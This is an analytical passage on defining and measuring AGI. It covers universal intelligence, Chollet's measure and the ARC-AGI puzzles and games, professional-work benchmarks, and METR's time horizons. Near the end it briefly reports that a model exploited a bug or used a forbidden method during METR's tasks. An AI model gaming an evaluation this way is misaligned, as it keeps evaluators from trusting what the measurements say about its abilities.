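Both attempts take human beings as the model of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) argue that this is a mistake because people are specialists. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed for survival, and we overlook the rest. We find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. On this view he is only better at chess than other people, not good at it. People also can't navigate by echolocation, as some animals can.

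Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the usual definitions of AGI all fail. If a definition covers every computable task, no system with finite resources can satisfy it. If it covers only what humans can do, it isn't general. And if it requires a system to perform a long list of tasks, nobody can finish the assessment because the list keeps growing.

According to the paper, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real conditions people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also address the objection that they are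 merely arguing about a word. They think the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field and can lead researchers to aim at imitating people.

Their case relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which doesn't support it very well, because almost all the problems the theorem covers are noise, and failing at those doesn't make people specialists in any interesting sense. Chess is a better example, because it has plenty of structure and people are still poor at it compared with machines. It shows that human ability is not a natural upper limit, and that the human level may be high on one task and low on another. This argument is stronger against the name "general" than against the tests, since a designer can accept it and still want to know whether a machine can do what people can.

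As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, which a system has if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills, which is close to Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiency. A system that can't yet do some job but could master it in an afternoon would fail a test of present skills but do very well on a test of adaptation. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the idea that one model should do everything, since they expect a system built only to fold proteins to do it better than one that also has to fold laundry.

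Their target still refers to people, because it requires a system to outperform them at everything they do. It also depends on which tasks are useful, and the paper leaves others to define usefulness. Measuring the speed of learning requires a sample of skills to learn and a rule for combining the results. A system that has already practised something similar will learn faster, so the designer has to decide how much it may know before the test begins.

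## Measuring how well a system learns and adapts

A list of abilities can cover only the tasks that somebody has thought of. A nurse who has passed every exam may still struggle when her hospital installs new software, and her manager may care more about how quickly she gets used to it than about her exam results. Tests of learning are meant to capture this by recording how well a system handles something new to it, so nobody has to list everything people can do.

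### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the most general version of this idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they make the range as wide as they can by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

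Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π, the agent, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum runs over all such environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ over its whole life. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
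- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn. A program that can only play chess scores almost nothing, since chess is one environment among infinitely many. The weights favour simple environments, which keeps the sum finite and avoids the No Free Lunch theorem, which applies when every possible problem counts equally. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer could run.

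Nobody can calculate the score exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and the agent's life in each may go on forever. The deeper obstacle is that no program can calculate K for every string of digits. If a program could do this, one could use it to write another program, of perhaps 10,000 bits, that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is above a million. But that second program is itself a description of the string, so the string's K is at most 10,000, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to environments.

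In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by generating random programs in a very small programming language, treating each as an environment, and averaging an agent's rewards over a large sample. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments get more weight without anyone calculating K. They tried this on several simple learning agents. However, they had to choose a programming language, and the choice matters a great deal.

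### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

K is defined only relative to a reference machine, the computer or language in which one writes the programs. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while one without it needs thousands.

Suppose the shortest programs for three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, and agent B does the opposite. A scores 0.5 and B scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, so A counts as more intelligent. On a second reference machine, the shortest program for the third environment is 1 bit long and the one for the first is 3 bits long. A then scores 0.125 and B scores 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, so B is six times as intelligent as A by this measure, although neither agent has changed.

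For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. One machine can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator, so the values of K on the two machines differ by at most the length of a translator. That difference is negligible when K is in the billions. But K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so with a 100-bit translator, switching machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

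Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For example, one can choose a machine on which the shortest programs all describe worlds that reward an agent for always pressing the same button, and never reward it again once it does anything else. An agent that only presses that button scores close to the maximum on that machine. A similar choice can make any agent that a computer could run look close to optimal, and an AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

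Probably nobody would use such a strange machine, and ordinary programming languages would give more sensible rankings. But there is no agreed test of which machines are natural, and choosing one amounts to choosing how much each task counts. *A Definition of AGI* also has to choose weights for its ten domains, but anyone can read and dispute them, whereas the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula are implicit in the choice of programming language.

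### Chollet's definition

François Chollet's 2019 definition doesn't try to cover every possible world. He limits the comparison to a stated scope of tasks, in practice tasks that matter to people, and asks how efficiently a system acquires skill at them. With slightly simplified notation, his formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

Here θ_T is the level of skill the system has to reach on a task, and ω_T is how much one values reaching it. C is a curriculum, the practice and feedback through which the system gets there, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The fraction at the end contains the main idea:

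- P, the priors, is how much of the solution the system already had before it started.
- E, the experience, is how much new and relevant information it received while practising.
- G, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution is still missing once one has the shortest program that fits the practice examples. If the examples give everything away, G is zero.

Suppose three programs reach the same skill at a card game with G = 0.6. The first starts with a tenth of the solution and needs experience worth 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second also starts with a tenth but needs experience worth 1.1, partly because it must process some facts several times to learn them, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. A programmer built the whole solution into the third, which needs no practice, so its fraction is 0.6 / (1 + 0) = 0.6. By Chollet's formula the first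 is by far the most intelligent, although a test of skill would rank all three equal.

This explains why ARC Prize says that developers can "buy" skill. More built-in knowledge or more practice raises performance but also increases the denominator.

Chollet defines G, P and E by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. His practical substitute was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. He designed the puzzles to require only what nearly everyone knows from early childhood, instead of trying to measure what each solver already knew. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), this knowledge includes the persistence of objects, the idea that agents have goals, counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world, and no two are the same.

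### Two generations of puzzles

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The examples might show blue outlines whose insides turn yellow, and the test grid might include an outline with a gap, which the solver should leave empty. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

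*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, most AI approaches stayed below 20% for five years. In 2024 the team MindsAI reached 55.5% in a contest that limited computing power. That December, OpenAI announced that a version of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation.

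ARC Prize (2025) credits the benchmark with identifying the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". But some of the puzzles could be solved by brute force. In a 2020 contest, the entrants together solved about half the hidden tasks, mostly with programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made brute force less useful by combining several rules in a task or making a rule depend on context. Its designers tested the tasks on members of the public with no special training. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two people solved. The average tester solved about 60%, so the claim that people can solve every task means that at least two testers solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

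In May 2025 the best models scored less than 5%. By December, the best entry in that year's contest had reached 24% at $0.20 per task, and the best commercial model about 38%. A system that had a model repeatedly check and revise its own answers reached 54%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 89.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November.

Those are large commercial models, but small teams with limited hardware also caught up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 prize with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard while running for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors without internet access. Several agents each write a program for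 the rule and test it on the examples, and another agent reviews and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many small improvements rather than a single idea.

### Games without instructions

The first two versions of ARC-AGI give the solver all the relevant information at once. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of games, each with several levels, in which the player has to discover that information. At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to try things, notice what changes, work out what would count as winning, and then do it.

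The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a person's baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, it scores

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. One that takes 20 scores 25%, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Only actions in the game count. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

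This brings the benchmark closer to Chollet's formula, because every action gives the agent some experience of the game. A system that tries everything may finish the level but will score badly.

The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An agent that scores 100% is therefore as efficient as a typical person who succeeded, which is a higher standard than matching the typical participant.

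Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent would score about 7.7% if it finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as people, or if it played as efficiently as people on a small share of the levels and failed the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July 2026. The score alone doesn't show which of these cases it resembled, but replays do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game.

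Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score at launch was 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. But in September, less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness.

### Astra's two scores

Both scores appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model chooses what to write in its notes, and only those notes carry forward. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense it when it becomes too long.

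The two headline scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, also come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

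The gap suggests that Astra can work out the games but loses track of what it has worked out. If a person forgot everything after each move except what they had written on a notepad, a low score would reflect their notes more than their ability to learn a game. The people in ARC Prize's tests kept their memories throughout, so in this respect the adapter gives the fairer comparison with them.

ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Chollet's reason, as The Decoder reports it, is that ordinary people need no instructions or tools for a new task, so an AGI shouldn't need "special handholding" either. That is a good objection to a harness designed for these particular games. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. Two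 older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, used Schema to reach a combined score of 99% on the public games. Opus played first, Fable replayed any game where Opus scored below 80, and the higher score counted. In Chollet's terms, some of the priors behind that result came from Schema's developers.

His objection is weaker against the adapter, which contains no knowledge of how to play. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning, as it would on any other task. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of how Astra performs as a product on these games. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and it also shows how much Astra depends on memory that its own notes don't provide.

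The choice of harness can change which model ranks first at learning unfamiliar games. In late 2026, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, while ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, apparently also with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without.

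Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It kept track of the games in its own compact notation, with symbols for the positions and lengths of moving parts and the order in which to move them. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as people do. The benchmark produced results that contradicted its own designers' prediction, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

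### Objections to the score as a measure of intelligence

An ARC-AGI score, unlike Chollet's formula, isn't divided by priors and experience. Counting actions measures the experience an agent gains within a game, but not what it had before. The puzzles were meant to control for prior knowledge by requiring only what everyone shares. But a solver that has practised on many thousands of similar puzzles has much more relevant knowledge than a person seeing one for the first time, even if the exact puzzle is new. The winners of the 2025 contest trained their system on large numbers of artificial puzzles. OpenAI hasn't published what it trained Astra on, so it's unclear how much of Astra's speed comes from learning quickly and how much from having seen similar games in training.

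Some very small models also do surprisingly well. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that a model with 7 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These models can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so high scores on the puzzles evidently don't require broad ability. A score has to be read together with what else a system can do.

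The three versions may not measure the same thing either. These scores are from ARC Prize:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are almost level on the puzzles, but their scores on the games are 70 points apart. GPT-5.6 beats Sonnet 5.5 on the puzzles and scores far lower on the games. Different harnesses may explain part of this disagreement, and squaring the scores exaggerates it. Still, comparing the versions is the kind of check Regnault ran on his thermometers, and the results from the three versions don't agree well enough for them to be measuring a single quantity. A defender would say that ARC Prize never meant them to, since it designed each version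 to test something the previous one had missed.

Another complaint is that people and models receive the same puzzle in different forms. People see a coloured picture and notice a shape at once, while a language model usually receives the grid as a long series of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend mainly on perception and much less on planning. If so, a model may fail for the same reason a person would if somebody read the picture aloud, cell by cell. This is a reason to doubt low scores, but not high ones.

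A solver may also reach a correct answer by the wrong rule. In the puzzle with the outlines, a solver that fills every shape in the left half of the grid will be right if the closed outlines are all there. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that the first two versions score only the final grid, and that action counts add information about efficiency. Changing a puzzle in a controlled way, such as moving the closed outlines to the right, can show whether a solver adapts its reasoning. Recordings of people's games can also show where they went wrong and changed their minds, though the paper uses these for comparison and not as the correct way to reason.

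The most serious doubt is whether success in small artificial worlds carries over to anything else. The games have fixed rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, was pleased to see Astra building them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the robustness of that ability the key unknown and expects "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. OpenAI announces in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark, but ARC Prize says that Astra has made meaningful progress and does not claim that it is AGI.

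### ARC Prize's stopping rule

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't enough to show that AGI has arrived. Chollet wrote in December 2024, after o3's result, that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. When ARC-AGI-3 was still in preview, the project's team stated the other half of the rule, which The Decoder quotes: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

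A single task that most people find easy and a system can't do is enough to show that the gap between them remains. Showing that the gap has closed is harder, because it requires knowing that no such task exists, and failing to think of one is weak evidence if few people have tried. After Astra's result, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "We lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. He did not say how much evidence would be enough.

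The rule could be turned into a measure. Suppose 200 test designers each get a month and the same budget. A task counts as easy if at least 80% of randomly chosen adults can do it, and as hard if the system fails more than half the time. The system passes if none of the designers finds a task that is easy for people and hard for the system. If as many as one designer in 67 could find such a task, there would be only about a 5% chance of all 200 failing, so a pass would be fairly strong evidence that such tasks had become rare. Anyone could check the result. But someone has to choose each number, and ARC Prize has not published numbers of this kind.

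Without them, the rule describes a continuing contest. Each round has an objective score, but its designers decide whether another round is needed. Progress can still be measured by how long each new test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 lasted about fifteen months before models reached roughly 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. If these periods keep shrinking despite the designers' best efforts, easy tasks that AI fails are becoming harder to find. Part of the trend may reflect developers spending more money and effort on such tests.

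The rule also depends on which tasks are allowed. If physical tasks such as folding laundry count, they already show that a chatbot is not an AGI, and no new puzzles are needed. A system could also be better than people at nearly everything that matters and still never qualify as an AGI under the rule, because it has one odd blind spot that a puzzle designer could keep exploiting. People have such blind spots too, as optical illusions show, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

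ARC Prize's next test may abandon the rule in practice. Faisal reports that the organisation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test for an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. This follows from its view that only humans can make open-ended discoveries. But few people ever invent anything important, and AI already helps with discoveries that are beyond almost everyone. As Faisal notes, ARC Prize itself points to two proofs from 2026, one about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI reported and one of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions that most people could not make, a system that fails it may still be able to do everything an ordinary person can. To keep to the rule, the designers will have to find kinds of invention that ordinary people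 find easy, such as making up a game for a bored child, and a way to score them.

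## Measuring the work a system can do

A firm that wants its invoices processed needs to know whether a system will process them correctly, and the system's score on unfamiliar games is of little help. Some definitions of AGI start from this practical concern. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

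The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test in 2005. To pass it, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share they can do acceptably measures progress. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. A program that could do every desk job would therefore not pass, because jobs like the last two require physical work.

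Unlike "everything humans can do", a definition of AGI based on work gives a test designer something to sample from. Governments publish lists of occupations, with the number of people in each and what they earn, and the designer can use these figures to weight the sample. But the designer still has to decide what "most" means.

### What "most" can mean

Suppose every job consists of ten equally long tasks, and a system can do eight of the ten in each job. It can do 80% of all tasks, which is well past "most", but it scores zero on Nilsson's measure because it can't do any whole job. The effect on employment could be anywhere between zero and 80%. If employers can separate the leftover tasks from the rest, two people can do what remains of ten jobs. But all ten people stay if the tasks can't be separated, for example because the person who deals with a difficult customer needs to have handled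 the easy part of the case too.

Counting wages instead of workers can change whether a system qualifies as doing most economically valuable work. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 earn $20,000 a year and 40 earn $80,000. A system that can do all the low-paid jobs covers 60% of workers but only 27% of wages, while one that can do all the high-paid jobs covers 40% of workers and 73% of wages.

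The choice of year also matters, because a capable system changes the economy it is measured against. Suppose a system can do work that accounts for $60 of every $100 in wages. If competition from the system cuts spending on that work to $20, while the other $40 stays the same, the system covers only a third of what employers pay for. It no longer does "most" of the work, even though it has not gotten any worse. A designer can avoid this by fixing the year, but then the definition becomes outdated. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and modern farm machinery does much of that work better than they did.

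A count of economically valuable work leaves out unpaid work, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complained. Childcare, for example, counts if two neighbours pay each other to look after their children, but not if each looks after their own.

### Tests built from professional work

Current tests cover samples of professional work, not the whole economy. They differ mainly in how their designers decide whether a system's work is good enough.

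OpenAI introduced the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on a similar benchmark for healthcare and finance, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as animations and building designs, that a person has already completed for a client. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

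Agents' Last Exam uses a program instead of human judges to score agents. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built it with more than 250 industry experts, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks come from 55 fields, excluding industries whose core work isn't digital. An agent works on a virtual computer with the usual professional software installed, and the program then checks the result against a reference answer that the agent can't see.

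A software change can pass every automated test and still be clumsy or hard to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades AI-written changes by whether the maintainer who decides what goes into a project would merge them.

These are results for each, with dates because models change quickly:

| Test | Standard for success | Best result | Date |
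|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | At least as good as a human expert's work | 70.9% of comparisons (GPT-5.2) | December 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept it | 2.5% of projects | October 2025 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Passes every automatic check | 45.9% of public tasks (Gemini 4 Carbon) | November 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A maintainer would merge it | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | November 2026 |

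The GDPval and Remote Labor Index figures predate the models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how much results depend on the choice of work than of what AI can do now. At GDPval's launch, the best model matched or beat the human expert in just under half of comparisons. A month later, the best agent managed one freelance project in 40. GDPval's clear instructions probably explain part of the gap. *DAYJOB* reports that expert graders rated 89% of the 220 published tasks as well specified. A freelance project has to be complete and good enough to hand over, and one broken file can make it unusable.

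A GDPval score of 70.9% doesn't mean that a firm could hand over 70.9% of its work. The score doesn't measure how bad a model's work is when it loses a comparison. An accountant who usually writes better reports than a colleague, but invents a figure in one of every 30, may be the worse person to employ.

Scores on Agents' Last Exam fall sharply as the tasks get harder. In the June 2026 paper, the strongest combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and fewer than 10% of the hardest. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that by November, four models from four companies had each passed more than 42% of the 122 public tasks. The leader passed 56 and GPT-6 Astra, in fourth place, passed 52, a gap too small to show much about which is better at work in general.

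The leaderboard also gives partial credit, which can change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol fully passed 30.3% of tasks and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash fully passed 29.5%, but with partial credit Sol scores 48.4% and M3.1 Flash scores 58.9%. An employer whose staff can finish incomplete work might prefer M3.1 Flash, while one that wants the system to work without help has a slight reason to prefer Sol.

A test that is graded automatically can include only work that a program can check. For example, Sun and colleagues would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no program could determine whether the result was right. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters. That task can be graded reliably, but it no longer requires the system to invent a game.

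The samples are also uneven across fields. Agents' Last Exam has 19 public tasks each in business, computing and health, but only two in law. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped agent benchmarks onto a US government database of occupations and found that management and legal work are substantially underrepresented, although both are highly digital and economically important. Goals in these fields are often ambiguous, and it can take a long time to learn whether a decision was good.

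In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to sample the whole economy. They expect AI revenue to come first from a few fields where a very capable system is worth a lot, so their benchmark covers chip design, biology, quantitative trading and similar work, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. This may be a sensible sample for an investor, but it can't show whether a system meets the charter's definition, because a system could master every field on the list without being able to do most of the work in the economy.

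Someone choosing among these tests also has to trust their owners to some extent. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), whose own office tasks are fully public, notes that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam publish only some of their tasks or restrict access to the reference answers. Sun and colleagues have released 150 of their 1,490 tasks and withhold the rest so that developers can't train on them. Withholding tasks also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair.

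An organisation can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own work, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's work is not typical of the economy, but for Epoch's purposes this test is better evidence than any public score.

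### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its unit is human working time, which makes the results easy to grasp and also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
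2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in brackets is 1 and p is one half.

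According to METR's report, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points put b at about 0.81. The curve puts GPT-5's chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours at 26%. Extrapolated, it reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

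A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled professional who is new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would be faster, so a two-hour task means one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over all jobs, because jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

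### Why half the time is often not enough

Long tasks depend on many steps going right. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Real work is often more forgiving, because one can notice and fix mistakes. If the same system corrects half of its errors before they do damage, its effective success rate per step rises to 97.5% and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 60%. Better checking may therefore greatly increase how much work a system can finish, even if the system does each step little better the first time.

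Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. If checking the AI's attempt takes one hour, and a person redoes the failures from scratch, the average is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, a saving of three. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine, an hour longer than doing the task without the AI. Two employers using the same model with the same success rate can therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions about its usefulness if their checking times differ.

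### METR's findings of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) repeats a press report that calls this about a working week, although 27 hours is nearer three and a half working days.

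METR also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on work that is hard to score, but they remain weaker at it than at coding.

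This difference probably arises because programs can check the answers to some tasks and not others, which also affects what people put in tests. When a program can check the answers, developers can train a model on the task by trial and error, and they can easily include the task in a benchmark. Benchmarks therefore contain a lot of the work that training improves most, and someone who extrapolates from them to the whole economy will tend to expect too much.

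The same report's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. The enlarged set of January 2026 had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Once a model succeeds at most of those 31, the set can hardly distinguish it from a much better one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the January set.

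Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. If two experts each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks, that takes 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. At the current rate of progress, models may be able to do longer tasks by the time the experts finish.

Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limits of the test. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older ones less. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated attempts in which the model exploited a bug or used a forbidden method.

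### How far to trust the hours

The doubling time of METR's trend is more certain than any particular time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

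A doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

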